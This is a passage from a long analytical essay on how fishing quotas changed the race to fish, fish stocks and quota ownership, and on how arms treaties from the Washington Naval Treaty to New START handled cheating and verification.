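In *Slowing the race to fish*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) studied a larger group of fisheries. They matched each of 39 American fisheries that had adopted quotas or similar shares with one that hadn't, and compared the timing of catches in each pair before and after the change. Seasons lengthened on average, and some of the fisheries that showed no effect already had rules that spread out the catch. The Environmental Defense Fund, which campaigns for such programs, cites another study in which the average season grew from 63 days to 245.

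In a few fisheries, the season became shorter under quotas. Birkenbach's dissertation, *More Value From the Same Fish* (2018), gives the example of New England, where the cod season lengthened but the haddock season shortened. Her explanation is that crews who can spread out their catch of a valuable species may catch cheaper species earlier to leave time for the valuable one. She found the same pattern in Norwegian data.

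A short or crowded season isn't always a sign of a race, either. In the scallop fishery, landings became more concentrated in certain weeks after quotas, yet boats went out less often in high winds. Owners who can choose their weeks may well choose the same ones. So although the wind studies cover fewer fisheries, they are better evidence of what skippers give up in a race.

### Did quotas save the fish?

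A slower race could help the fish as well as the crews. Quota holders own a fixed percentage of every future catch, so they have a reason to support a lower cap now if it will bring more fish later. *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) is the best-known test of this idea. It used data on 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, of which 121 had adopted quotas by the end. It counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was less than a tenth of its previous record. By 2003, about 27% of the world's fisheries had collapsed by this measure, and quota fisheries were about half as likely to have collapsed as the rest.

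Costello and colleagues checked whether governments had given quotas to fisheries that were already healthier. Fisheries that later adopted quotas had been heading toward collapse much like the others. The researchers also limited some comparisons to the same ecosystems or kinds of fish, matched quota fisheries with similar ones without quotas, and compared individual fisheries with their own past. In the matched comparisons, the share of fisheries without quotas that had collapsed rose by about half a percentage point a year, and each year under quotas roughly cancelled that year's rise.

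These checks account fairly well for differences that existed before quotas, but less well for changes made at the same time. A government may lower the cap and hire inspectors in the same year it introduces quotas, and Costello and colleagues compared quota fisheries with all others, whether or not those had a cap. Their measure of collapse also relies on catches rather than fish in the water. A fishery that once landed 10,000 tonnes and now lands 900 counts as collapsed, even if the regulator has set a limit of 900 so that a depleted stock can recover.

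Melnychuk and colleagues (2012) separated the effect of a fleet-wide cap from that of individual shares. Catches stayed closer to the target when fishers had individual shares, but neither caps nor shares had a detectable effect on the amount of fish in the sea. *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives*, a study of groundfish on North America's west coast, found that stocks with a cap but no individual shares also generally stayed within their targets. It concluded that several ways of dividing the catch can work if the cap follows scientific advice and is enforced. But it probably underestimated the benefit of shares in British Columbia, because almost every stock there had them.

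Essington (2010), in *Ecological indicators display reduced variation in North American catch share fisheries*, reached a similar result with a different method. He compared 15 programs in the United States and Canada, including halibut, with their own past, with fisheries that had no shares, or with both. On average, fish populations, fishing pressure and landings hardly changed, but they varied less from year to year. The variance of landings fell by 62%, and fishing pressure and the ratio of catch to quota also became significantly steadier. Alaska's sablefish boats, for example, went from catching 30% more than their limit to catching about the limit, although the comparison fishery improved too.

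The finding that populations didn't grow is weak evidence against quotas. Of the eight fisheries for which Essington could find an official target, five already had more fish than the target when quotas began, so managers had no reason to build those stocks up further. Three of the eight had been fishing harder than their targets allowed before quotas, and none was afterwards. Steadiness also helps, because a single large overshoot can do lasting harm to a small stock.

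For the first year of Alaska's halibut quotas, IPHC (1995) reported longer seasons, but the halibut population was still declining and landings were the lowest in 11 years. The quotas ended the one-day openings but did not reverse the stock's natural swings. Pew Charitable Trusts (2014), summarizing several studies, likewise credits shares with ending the race but warns that they can't make up for a cap set above scientific advice. The evidence supports the view that the cap provides most of the protection for the fish, while individual shares stop people from endangering themselves to catch them.

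The remaining complaint, that the shares went to the wrong people, is separate from the race for fish and is still debated. *Fair Shares* (2026), an analysis of American programs by the Center for Agriculture and Food Systems, starts from the view that fisheries are a public resource and should benefit the public.

### Discarded fish and false reports

Quotas can tempt fishers to throw back less valuable fish. Suppose large halibut sell for $3 a pound and small ones for $2. A skipper with a quota of 1,000 pounds earns $1,000 more if he fills it with large fish instead of small ones, so he may throw the small ones back, often dead. Fishers call this high-grading. In a race he would have less time for it, but he would also waste fish through lost gear and careless handling. Essington found that the proportion of the target fish thrown back fell by about 30% with quotas, which suggests that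 ending the race reduced discards more than high-grading increased them. But he had discard data for only three fisheries.

Individual quotas also give skippers a stronger reason to misreport their catch. Under a shared cap, a skipper who hides 1,000 pounds of fish delays the closing date slightly, which benefits every boat. If he has his own quota, hiding 1,000 pounds lets him catch another 1,000 himself. Studies based on official landings will miss any fish hidden this way, so some of the measured improvement in how closely catches match quotas may not be real.

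Alaska's regulators expected both problems. They banned high-grading and required skippers to radio before landing. Inspectors were to monitor landings at sixteen main ports and make random checks elsewhere, while a system like a debit card subtracted each catch from the holder's account. If a skipper went slightly over his quota, the excess was taken off his quota for the next year, and larger excesses could lead to confiscation. Pautzke and Oliver report that enforcement was estimated to cost $2.7 million a year. The fishery was worth many times that and could afford it, but such checks would be much harder for a poor country with hundreds of small landing places.

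### Why limits on boats and days wear out

Many regulators first tried limiting boats or days at sea. As in Alaska's salmon fishery, licence holders responded by putting more fishing power into each boat, which economists call "capital stuffing". According to Pfeiffer and colleagues, regulators then limited tonnage, horsepower, electronics and crew numbers, but the race for fish continued within those limits.

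Some gains in fishing power come without any deliberate attempt to evade the rules. In the 1980s, Alaska's sablefish crews began using circle hooks, which doubled the fishing power of each boat. The number of boats was also growing, and in the eastern Gulf of Alaska the season fell from 180 days in 1984 to 20 in 1990. If a regulator had frozen the number of boats and fishing days before the crews switched hooks, fishing effort would still have doubled.

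In most years the changes are smaller, such as better sonar, stronger nets or more accurate navigation. Fisheries scientists call the accumulated effect technological creep. In 2019, Maria Palomares and Daniel Pauly reviewed dozens of estimates and concluded that a boat's fishing power grows by an average of roughly 2% a year over the long run, enough to double in about 35 years. Estimates from short periods tend to be higher, partly because researchers often study the years when a new device is spreading.

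If better gear raises a boat's fishing power by 2% a year, a limit of 200 days at sea allows as much fishing after ten years as 244 days would have at the start. To keep the real effort constant, the regulator would have to remove about four days in the first year and make further cuts every year after that. Each cut takes days from people who have broken no rule, so they are likely to resist it. Meanwhile, the owners who upgrade fastest gain an advantage over the rest. A quota measured in fish doesn't need this adjustment, because better gear lets the holder catch his share more cheaply but doesn't make the share larger.

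Creep can also hide a decline in fish stocks. If boats' gear improves by 2% a year, they fish almost 50% more effectively after 20 years. If their catch per day is the same as it was at the start, about a third of the fish have gone, even though the stock may seem stable.

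## Who ended up holding the fishing quotas?

A skipper who owns a fixed share of the catch can't increase it by fishing harder, but most quota systems let him buy more from other owners. Much of the competition therefore shifted from catching fish to buying quota. Buyers and sellers didn't start out equal, because most governments gave the first quotas to whoever had caught the most when boats were still racing for fish.

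### The first owners

New Zealand introduced tradable quotas for 26 species in 1986. The government gave them away in perpetuity, according to Connor's *Changes in Fleet Capacity and Ownership of Harvesting Rights*. For inshore species, a fisher's quota depended on his catch in the best two of three qualifying years. This protected fishers who had been ill for one of those years, but those who had held back in all three permanently received less. Most part-timers had already gone, because a new legal definition of a commercial fisherman in 1983 stopped an estimated 1,500 to 1,800 of them from renewing their permits. They had done little of the fishing.

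Allocating quotas by past catch, or grandfathering, makes them easier to introduce because it satisfies the owners with the largest catches, many of whom still owe money on boats they bought under the old rules. A government can discourage a last-minute race to build up catch records by basing quotas on years that have already passed, as long as nobody expected the rule. After one such allocation, people expect another, so anyone using a resource that may soon be capped, such as an unregulated fish stock or AI chips, has a reason to build up a record of use early.

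### The case against Iceland

Iceland based its first quotas for cod and other bottom fish on what each boat had caught between November 1980 and October 1983. In 1990 parliament made the quotas indefinite and largely tradable. They belonged to the boat owners, and the crews who had helped catch the fish got none.

Two fishermen, Erlingur Haraldsson and Örn Sveinsson, had to lease quota from other owners. In 2001 they fished without any and reported themselves. After Iceland's courts convicted and fined them, they complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors an international treaty on civil and political rights.

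In October 2007 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Iceland had discriminated against the fishers who had brought the complaint. The majority accepted that Iceland could limit catches, and that favouring existing fishers might have been reasonable as a temporary measure. It objected that owners who stopped fishing could sell or lease their quotas instead of returning them to the state, so quotas based on a few years' catches had become permanent property. Several members dissented. The Committee's *Follow up of the Human Rights Committee on individual communications* (2008) lists adequate compensation among the remedies it recommended.

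The decision wasn't binding, and Iceland kept its system, but in 2009 it opened a summer coastal fishery to small boats without quota. These boats share a catch limit, and the fishery closes when they reach it, so admitting newcomers also brought back, on a small scale, the race to catch fish before others do.

### How far ownership narrowed

The table shows how ownership changed in four places.

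| Fishery | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland, all quota | Share of the ten largest companies | 24% (1991) | 52% (2020), then 57.7% |
| Denmark: herring, mackerel and industrial fish | Share of the 16 largest holders | 53% (2012) | 66% (2017) |
| New Zealand, 15 inshore finfish | Average number of owners per species | 461 (1986) | 186 (2018) |
| Alaska halibut | Number of quota holders | About 4,800 (1995) | About 2,500 (mid-2010s) |

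The latest Icelandic figure comes from *Cross-ownership in the Icelandic seafood industry*, in which the research institute Matís updated its 2020 report, which had found 52%. The Danish figures come from *Quota concentration in the Danish fishing industry* (2017), a report by the national audit office, Rigsrevisionen, that warns that the ministry's records were poor.

Quotas didn't create all of this inequality. According to Connor, 5% of the inshore fleet already took two thirds of the catch before New Zealand had quotas. Stewart, Moriarity and Yandle, in *Consolidation and control in the New Zealand quota managed inshore fishery*, found that quota ownership in all 18 inshore species they studied was unconcentrated by the standards of American competition regulators. Ownership was more concentrated in deepwater fishing, which favours large vessels. An earlier study had found that four owners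 held more than 80% of the quota for hoki and orange roughy.

Owning quota and catching fish have also become separate businesses. The four largest buyers of New Zealand's inshore finfish own an average of 38% of the quota for each species. They catch only 13% of the fish but receive 63%. Independent fishers do much of the catching, using annual catch rights from the company that buys their fish. Many of these arrangements have lasted for decades and suit both sides, but a fisher who owns no quota has little bargaining power if one company is both his only source of catch rights and his only buyer.

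### Carlos Rafael and the buyers of his fleet

In 2010 New England's groundfish fishery, which catches cod, haddock and flounder, divided most of its catch among "sectors", groups of permit holders who pool quota based on their permits' past catches. The region's largest owner was Carlos Rafael of New Bedford, Massachusetts, known in the press as the Codfather.

Cod quota was scarce, while haddock quota was plentiful and cheap. Rafael reported cod and other restricted fish as haddock. Suppose leasing quota costs $1 a pound for cod and 5 cents a pound for haddock. An owner who reports 10,000 pounds of cod as haddock saves $9,500, which helps him outbid an honest owner for the next permit. Cheating therefore helps an owner compete in the quota market in the same way that efficient fishing does, by lowering his costs.

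Rafael explained his methods to tax agents posing as criminals interested in his business. In 2017 he pleaded guilty to misreporting about 780,000 pounds of fish, among other crimes, and a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison. Sectors are supposed to monitor their own members, but Rafael's boats dominated his sector, and regulators shut it down that year.

A 2019 settlement required Rafael to leave commercial fishing but let him sell his permits. Blue Harvest Fisheries bought a large part of his groundfish fleet in 2020 for about $25 million. Blue Harvest belonged to Bregal Partners, a private-equity firm. Such firms buy businesses with investors' money and usually aim to sell them within some years. In 2022 the reporter Will Sennott, writing for ProPublica and The New Bedford Light, reported that charges for fuel, leased quota and other costs reduced the pay of Blue Harvest's crews.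 Blue Harvest went bankrupt in 2023.

Private equity ownership weakens the argument that quota owners will protect the fish for the sake of future catches. A fund that plans to sell its quota in five years benefits from a healthy fish stock only if the next buyer can tell that the stock is healthy and will pay more for the quota as a result.

### Why ceilings leak

Since 2007 the Magnuson-Stevens Act, the main American fisheries law, has required new quota programs to cap each owner's share so that nobody acquires an "excessive" one. Regional councils choose the limit, and the requirement did not cover New England's sectors. New England adopted a cap only in 2017, limiting each owner to an average of 15.5% across the groundfish stocks, which still allowed seven owners to hold everything. Alaska's halibut caps are far stricter, between 0.5% and 1.5% depending on the area. The number of holders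 there still fell by about half, but no owner could acquire a share as large as Carlos Rafael's in New England.

Iceland's main limit on one company's share of the quota is 12%, so nine companies could own all of it. In January 2023, the largest holder, Brim, had 11.34%, according to the Directorate of Fisheries' *Combined catch share* (2023). The bigger weakness, as Matís explains, is that a company's holdings don't include the quota of another firm in which it owns less than half. Suppose a company has 12% and owns 49% of three others that have 12% each. All four comply, although the first has a strong influence over 48% of the quota. A draft bill in 2025 would have counted companies together once cross-ownership reached 20%, but it met heavy criticism and went no further.

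Companies can also get around a ceiling by leasing. New Zealand limits ownership of permanent quota but not of the annual catch rights that come with it, so a company can lease a larger share than it is allowed to buy. New England's ceiling has the same gap. New Zealand's ministers can also grant exemptions. Fisheries New Zealand's *Application by Pelco NZ Limited to hold quota over aggregation limits* (2024) records a decision to let one company hold 55.3% of the blue mackerel quota, subject to conditions.

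In Denmark, weak administration undermined the ceilings on quota ownership. Rigsrevisionen found that the ministry had twice changed its method of calculation in ways that let owners buy more, and had failed to stop trades that took buyers over the limit. Prosecutors then accused Henning Kjeldsen, one of the so-called quota kings, of using proxy companies to get around the ceilings. According to Maritime Danmark's *Dom i sag om millionerstatninger til fiskere*, a court fined him 54 million kroner in 2021, but a higher court, Landsretten, acquitted him the next year. Landsretten held that exceeding a ceiling hadn't clearly been a crime under the rules of the time, which gave an owner three months to sell the excess, so it never had to decide who really owned the companies.

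A political deal in 2017 led to stricter rules. Since 2021 Danish officials have counted toward each owner's quota a calculated share for businesses the owner influences through loans and other financial ties. *Notat om udviklingen i kvotekoncentrationen i perioden 2021 til 2024* (2025), a report by the fisheries agency, Landbrugs- og Fiskeristyrelsen, covers the results. For herring, mackerel and industrial fish, where the ceiling is 10%, owners with at least 5% each held 37.5% of the quota in 2021 and 27.4% in 2024. The ceiling made holdings more even among the largest owners, but little of the quota they gave up reached small ones. Owners with at least 3% each still had about two thirds of the total, and the number with less than 0.5% fell from 164 to 85.

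### Reserving quota for fishers and communities

Alaska tried to keep investors out of the halibut fishery by requiring most people who bought quota to be on board when their boats fished it. But many of the original recipients could hire skippers to fish their quota, including any they bought later. In 2014 regulators closed much of this gap by banning hired skippers for quota bought after February 2010. An owner-on-board rule works fairly well against private equity, because a fund can't be on board, but a ruthless skipper can still buy quota.

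In Denmark, small coastal boats that joined a special scheme received extra cod and sole quota. They could also buy quota from boats over 17 metres but couldn't sell quota to them. Small owners still kept leaving, with the number holding under 0.5% of the quota for cod, plaice and similar fish falling by about 17% between 2021 and 2024.

Two Alaskan programs for villages had very different results. Since 1992 one program has reserved part of the Bering Sea catch, now about a tenth in most groundfish fisheries, for groups that represent 65 western villages. The groups first leased out the quota and later used the income to buy boats and stakes in fishing companies. The other program has let villages on the Gulf of Alaska buy halibut and sablefish quota since 2004, but only at market prices. This was of little use to villages without money, and only a handful have bought any.

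New Zealand's Māori tribes also received quota outright, as a settlement of claims under the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi. According to Te Ara, the government's encyclopedia, an interim agreement in 1989 began with a transfer of 10% of the quota. In 1992 the government also paid for a half share in Sealord, a large fishing company, and promised the tribes 20% of the quota for species that joined the system later. The settlement made Māori major owners, and the law largely prevents them from selling this quota to outsiders. It did less to put Māori on boats, because many tribes hold small amounts of quota for many species and find it easier to lease it to large companies.

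An auction would avoid rewarding past catches. In the earlier trading example, a unit of fish was worth 0.9 to the ruthless skipper and 0.7 to the careful one. If the state auctioned the whole catch, the ruthless skipper would win it for slightly over 0.7 and keep about 0.2. The careful skipper would get nothing, whereas with free equal quotas he could sell his half for 0.40. Most of the money would go to the public, but the ruthless skipper would still end up with all the fish, as he did under trading. The Faroe Islands began auctioning part of their quota in 2016, and a new government ended the practice after the 2019 election.

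Iceland chose to charge owners more instead. The government estimated that a 2025 bill would have raised Brim's fee for 2023 from 1.1 billion krónur to 2.1 billion (Stjórnarráð Íslands, 2025). Parliament passed changes to the fee in 2025, and Brim (2026) complained that they left future charges uncertain. A fee on catches recovers some of the value of the original gift but, like the tax in the skippers' contest, doesn't change how the shares are divided.

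### Were the buyers more ruthless or only more efficient?

Fewer owners and fewer boats can be a benefit. After Alaska's crab fisheries adopted quotas in 2005, the number of boats fishing for red king crab in Bristol Bay fell from about 250 to 89 in one season. The boats that left had been burning fuel to catch crab that the others could have caught. Joshua Abbott and colleagues later found that crews spent about as many total hours fishing as before, but with fewer people sharing the work. Crews' share of the revenue fell, but many of those who kept their jobs earned more per day.

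The savings weren't automatic. In New Zealand, Connor found that the total tonnage of domestic boats under 33 metres was no lower in 1998 than at its peak in 1982, although some of the larger of these boats had probably moved offshore. In *Insights into the performance of Iceland´s ITQ system*, Byrne (2021) reports that Iceland's boats now burn little fuel for the fish they catch, partly because the stocks have grown. He also notes that efficiency gains from such systems have been much smaller than economists expected.

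You can't tell from concentration figures whether owners outbid their rivals through these savings, ruthlessness, cheap loans or the profits from a large quota received for free. Most of the buyers were probably more efficient or better financed, since consolidation went furthest in deepwater fisheries, where large vessels have an obvious advantage, and Pfeiffer and colleagues found that boats that stayed in quota fisheries mostly became more careful about the weather. But nothing in the market stopped Rafael from becoming New England's largest owner, and it took a criminal investigation to remove him.

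### Choices that decide who holds the quota

A government can combine equal shares with catch records. If it divided half the quota equally and half by catch record between the two skippers in the earlier race, the careful one would get 42% and the ruthless one 58%. The ruthless skipper would still gain, because he made only 0.44 by racing. If the quota can be freely traded, though, the first allocation mostly determines who gets paid, and later trades determine who fishes. A government that wants particular people to keep fishing also has to restrict sales and leases, and accept that some surplus boats will stay.

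Limits on quota holdings work best when they are set before the first sale and cover leased quota and linked companies. Officials tend to give owners who exceed a limit years to comply. For example, two Danish owners above the 4% limit for cod, plaice and similar fish have until June 2028 to sell.

How long quota lasts also matters. Jeremy Helson, who heads an industry group, argues in The Spinoff's *The good, the bad and the fishy* that New Zealand's system succeeded largely because quota is permanent, which gives owners a reason to look after the fish. American quota permits last ten years but renew automatically unless the government revokes or changes them. Permanent quota is hard to take back because many of today's owners bought it at full price from people who got it free. This obstacle may be smaller than it looks. Byrne measured it in Iceland from what owners had spent on quota and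 found that by 2016 it was generally less than 60% as large as it could have been.

Longer notice would reduce the owners' loss further. If quota earns the same amount every year and its owner discounts future income at 8% a year, ending the right in ten years takes away 46% of its value, but ending it in 25 years takes away only 15%. In the last few years before the right ended, owners would have little reason to leave fish in the sea, so the catch cap would need closer enforcement.

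## Did arms treaties stop the least scrupulous state from gaining?

Arms treaties work much like fishing quotas, except in how they are enforced. They set a total for each side, or a ratio between the sides, so that nobody has to keep building just to avoid falling behind. A skipper who exceeds his quota may have to face inspectors and a court, but a government that exceeds an arms limit faces only its rivals, who can protest, build more weapons themselves or go to war. An unscrupulous government can still gain by secretly breaking the limit, or by legally putting its effort into weapons the treaty doesn't restrict.

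### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, the United States and Japan were building battleships at great expense, and Britain was planning new ones. In February 1922, the three countries signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. The treaty text, printed in the State Department's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limits each navy's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and, separately, of aircraft carriers.

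| Navy | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The ratios largely grandfathered in existing fleets, and each delegation fought to keep the ships it had nearly finished. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, Japan insisted on keeping the battleship *Mutsu*. In return, the Americans completed two more battleships and the British could build two new ones.

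Japan did well out of the Washington Naval Treaty. When the talks began, its capital-ship fleet was 55% the size of the American one and its economy only 18%, according to *Washington Naval Treaty*, an online encyclopedia entry. The treaty allowed Japan 60% of the American fleet in capital ships. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* reports that Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, recognized that a treaty limiting his own fleet would also shrink the American one. The treaty also stopped the United States from strengthening its bases in the Philippines and Guam, close to Japan.

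Competition moved to cruisers. The treaty limited other warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but didn't limit their number, so navies built cruisers of almost exactly that size. By the end of 1930, the five powers had started building nearly fifty. According to a U.S. Navy history, the treaty also encouraged navies to turn the hulls of unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them. Japan designed a small carrier, *Ryūjō*, to stay under 10,000 tons, because ships below that size didn't count as carriers. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, counted these smaller ships as carriers and limited the total tonnage of cruisers.

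Some navies also understated their ships' weight. The treaties counted "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel, and each government reported its own figures. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put into Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion. British dockyard staff quietly measured her and found she was well over the 10,000-ton limit, but the British government didn't protest. Japan declared its *Mogami*-class cruisers at 8,500 tons, but they ended up above 11,000. Japan had already used up its allowance for cruisers with 8-inch guns, so it gave these ships smaller guns in turrets it could replace later. It switched them to 8-inch guns in 1939, after leaving the treaties.

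Cheating on this scale brought little advantage. An extra thousand tons lets a cruiser carry thicker armour or more guns, but doesn't change the balance between fleets. Some of the *Mogami*s' extra weight came from repairs, because Japan had put so many guns on such light hulls that a typhoon damaged two of the ships in 1935.

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Treaty, and the limits ended two years later. Many of its officers had always resented the 60% ratio. The remaining powers dropped their limits on total tonnage, as Naval Gazing (2019) describes, and in 1937 Japan started building *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice the size the treaty had allowed. This freedom didn't help Japan for long. Its navy estimated that it had about 70% of American strength in late 1941, and that American shipbuilding would reduce this to about 30% by 1944.

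The treaty probably didn't leave the United States with a weaker fleet. Until 1934, Congress didn't fund all the ships the treaties allowed, while Japan built close to its limits, so some of Japan's relative gain came from low American spending. The freeze on bases may have done more harm, since the Philippines and Guam fell quickly once war came. But nobody can know whether Congress would have paid to fortify them, or how many battleships each country would have built without a treaty.

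### What inspectors see besides weapons

The Washington Treaty had no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the treaty was possible partly because it didn't need them. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers would notice an extra one in time for rivals to respond. Spies couldn't detect small excesses in tonnage, but the British Admiralty thought these hardly mattered.

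Where spying isn't enough, a state can let inspectors in, but this creates what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency–security trade-off. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it, and the state may lose a war as a result. This makes arms inspections riskier than fishery inspections, since a fisherman loses nothing when an official weighs his catch.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm in secret and another watches it. Let *k* be the yearly cost of a secret programme, λ its chance of success each year, and *G* what success is worth compared with losing the deal. *S* is the most the other state can offer for compliance, and τ is the chance of detecting the programme in a year if it hasn't yet succeeded. Leaving out the discounting of future years, cheating doesn't pay if

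[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Suppose *k* is 2, *G* is 100 and *S* is 20. If the programme has a 10% chance of success, the expected gain from a year of cheating is 8, and the other state must detect it at least 33% of the time. If the chance is 20%, the expected gain rises to 18 and the required detection rate rises to 87.5%.

Suppose that any inspections that detect cheating more than half the time would also reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack than keep the deal. The inspected state then can't safely allow them. In the first example, a deal is still possible if inspections detect cheating between 33% and 50% of the time. In the second, no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

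In this model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. They wouldn't have to trust each other. Even an unscrupulous government would comply, because it would lose more than it gained by cheating.

Officials worried about this trade-off long before anyone modeled it. Between the wars, governments discussed limits on armies and air forces, but factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, so spying wouldn't have been enough to check compliance. France insisted on inspections. Britain refused them, partly because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. It feared that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany.

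In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) explains in *Proving the Negative* that earthquake monitors couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspections also gave both sides a chance to spy. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

Coe and Vaynman also examine Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes but also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction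 as evidence that he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

The archives are good evidence that officials cared about the trade-off, but not that it alone prevented agreements. Governments may also cite security to avoid inspections they dislike for other reasons. Coe and Vaynman themselves report that Soviet leaders in the 1980s concluded that their military opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

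Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, adds that governments use treaties to seek an advantage over their rivals. A government with that aim might reject a deal even if compliance were easy to check. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government seeking superiority should want it at the lowest cost, but this doesn't help if the other side refuses to accept that superiority.

### Missile launchers and warheads

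SALT I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, limited weapons that each side could count by satellite. Its interim agreement froze launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles for five years, at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. It also limited launchers on submarines to 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its launchers from them.

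An earlier American proposal for a freeze had failed in 1964 because it required inspections that Moscow rejected. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the later success. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) put more weight on a change in the missiles. In the early 1960s, Soviet military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in underground silos and the space rockets had grown much larger, so American analysts could tell them apart. Both the better satellites and the change in the missiles seem necessary, since analysts had to see the silos and know what they were for.

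The freeze left out bombers and didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites couldn't count. By 1975 the United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each. It was also fitting 31 submarines with 16 Poseidon missiles each, and each Poseidon usually carried ten warheads. Together these came to about 6,600 warheads on 1,046 launchers, all within the freeze. The Soviet Union followed a few years later and eventually put up to ten warheads on each of 308 SS-18s, its largest missiles.

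The Soviet Union also replaced many of its smaller missiles with the much more powerful SS-19. American negotiators had said they would object to any large increase in size, but the Soviet side never agreed to their definition of a heavy missile. The replacement therefore took advantage of vague wording and wasn't clearly a violation. Neither side seems to have gained much from outright cheating.

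The United States probably wasn't worse off for signing SALT I. In 1972 it had no plans to build more launchers, while the Soviet Union was still building them. The United States had begun to deploy missiles with several warheads in 1970, so the treaty didn't start that competition, although the freeze on launchers made extra warheads more attractive. By the end of the decade, many Americans feared that the big Soviet missiles could destroy American silos in a first strike. Without the freeze, the Soviet Union might have had just as many warheads per missile and more missiles to put them on, but we can't tell from the record whether that race would have been worse than the one that happened.

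### Weapons that resemble civilian goods

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 kinds of weapons technology. For each, they asked how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and businesses use it. The second question matters because inspecting something with many uses can reveal many unrelated secrets. Some technologies changed over time, so the study had 29 cases.

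| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Two cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Best prospects for a treaty | Sixteen cases, including warships and aircraft. Treaties rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Six cases, including nuclear technology. Treaties need intrusive inspections, which states can often accept | Five cases, including cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology. A "dead zone" for treaties |

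The table helps explain why many countries accept inspections of their nuclear plants. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so outsiders have to look inside. But the plant is usually separate from the armed forces, so inspecting it reveals little about them.

Anti-satellite weapons became harder to ban once spacecraft could dock with one another, because a craft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. In 1978 the Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States couldn't find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Neither side wanted inspectors near its satellites, and three rounds of talks failed.

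The pattern is plausible, but Vaynman and Volpe classified the cases themselves, and the group with the best prospects has only two cases. They expect military AI to fall into the dead zone, though a data centre is easier to find than the software running in it.

Biotechnology was the only technology in the dead zone with a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe count the treaty as support for their theory because nobody could verify compliance. That is a fair judgment of how well the treaty worked, but governments did sign it, so states can sometimes reach an agreement even when compliance is hard to check.

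### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but allows research and production for medicine, defence and other peaceful purposes. A fermenter that makes a vaccine can also make anthrax, so a violation may depend on what the owner intends. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

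The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme. Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, did much of the work. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. The West learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

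Of the four treaties, this one gave a cheater the largest advantage, at least in theory. As with its hidden whale catches, the Soviet Union secretly kept doing what others had agreed to stop. But it never used the weapons in a war, and it already had thousands of nuclear warheads, so it is hard to say how much the programme added to its power.

The United States had less to lose from the ban than it might seem, because President Nixon had ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, before the convention existed. The Soviet programme was also older than the convention and would probably have continued without it. The ban may still have made other countries less careful about their defences, and it may have kept some smaller countries from building weapons. Russia never opened its main military biological sites to foreign inspectors, so outsiders still can't measure what it gained.

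Later attempts to add inspections faced the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk without catching determined cheats.

### New START

The superpowers had partly solved the problem in 1987 with the INF Treaty, which banned land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The final treaty allowed narrower access. At a Soviet factory that made both banned and permitted missiles, a sensor could identify the banned type without revealing the technical details of the others.

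New START, which took effect in 2011, used similar compromises. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could have up to 800 launchers and bombers, including those out of service. Each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts could cover to hide their design. The two governments also exchanged data on their forces twice a year, gave each missile and bomber an identifying number, and told each other when they moved one.

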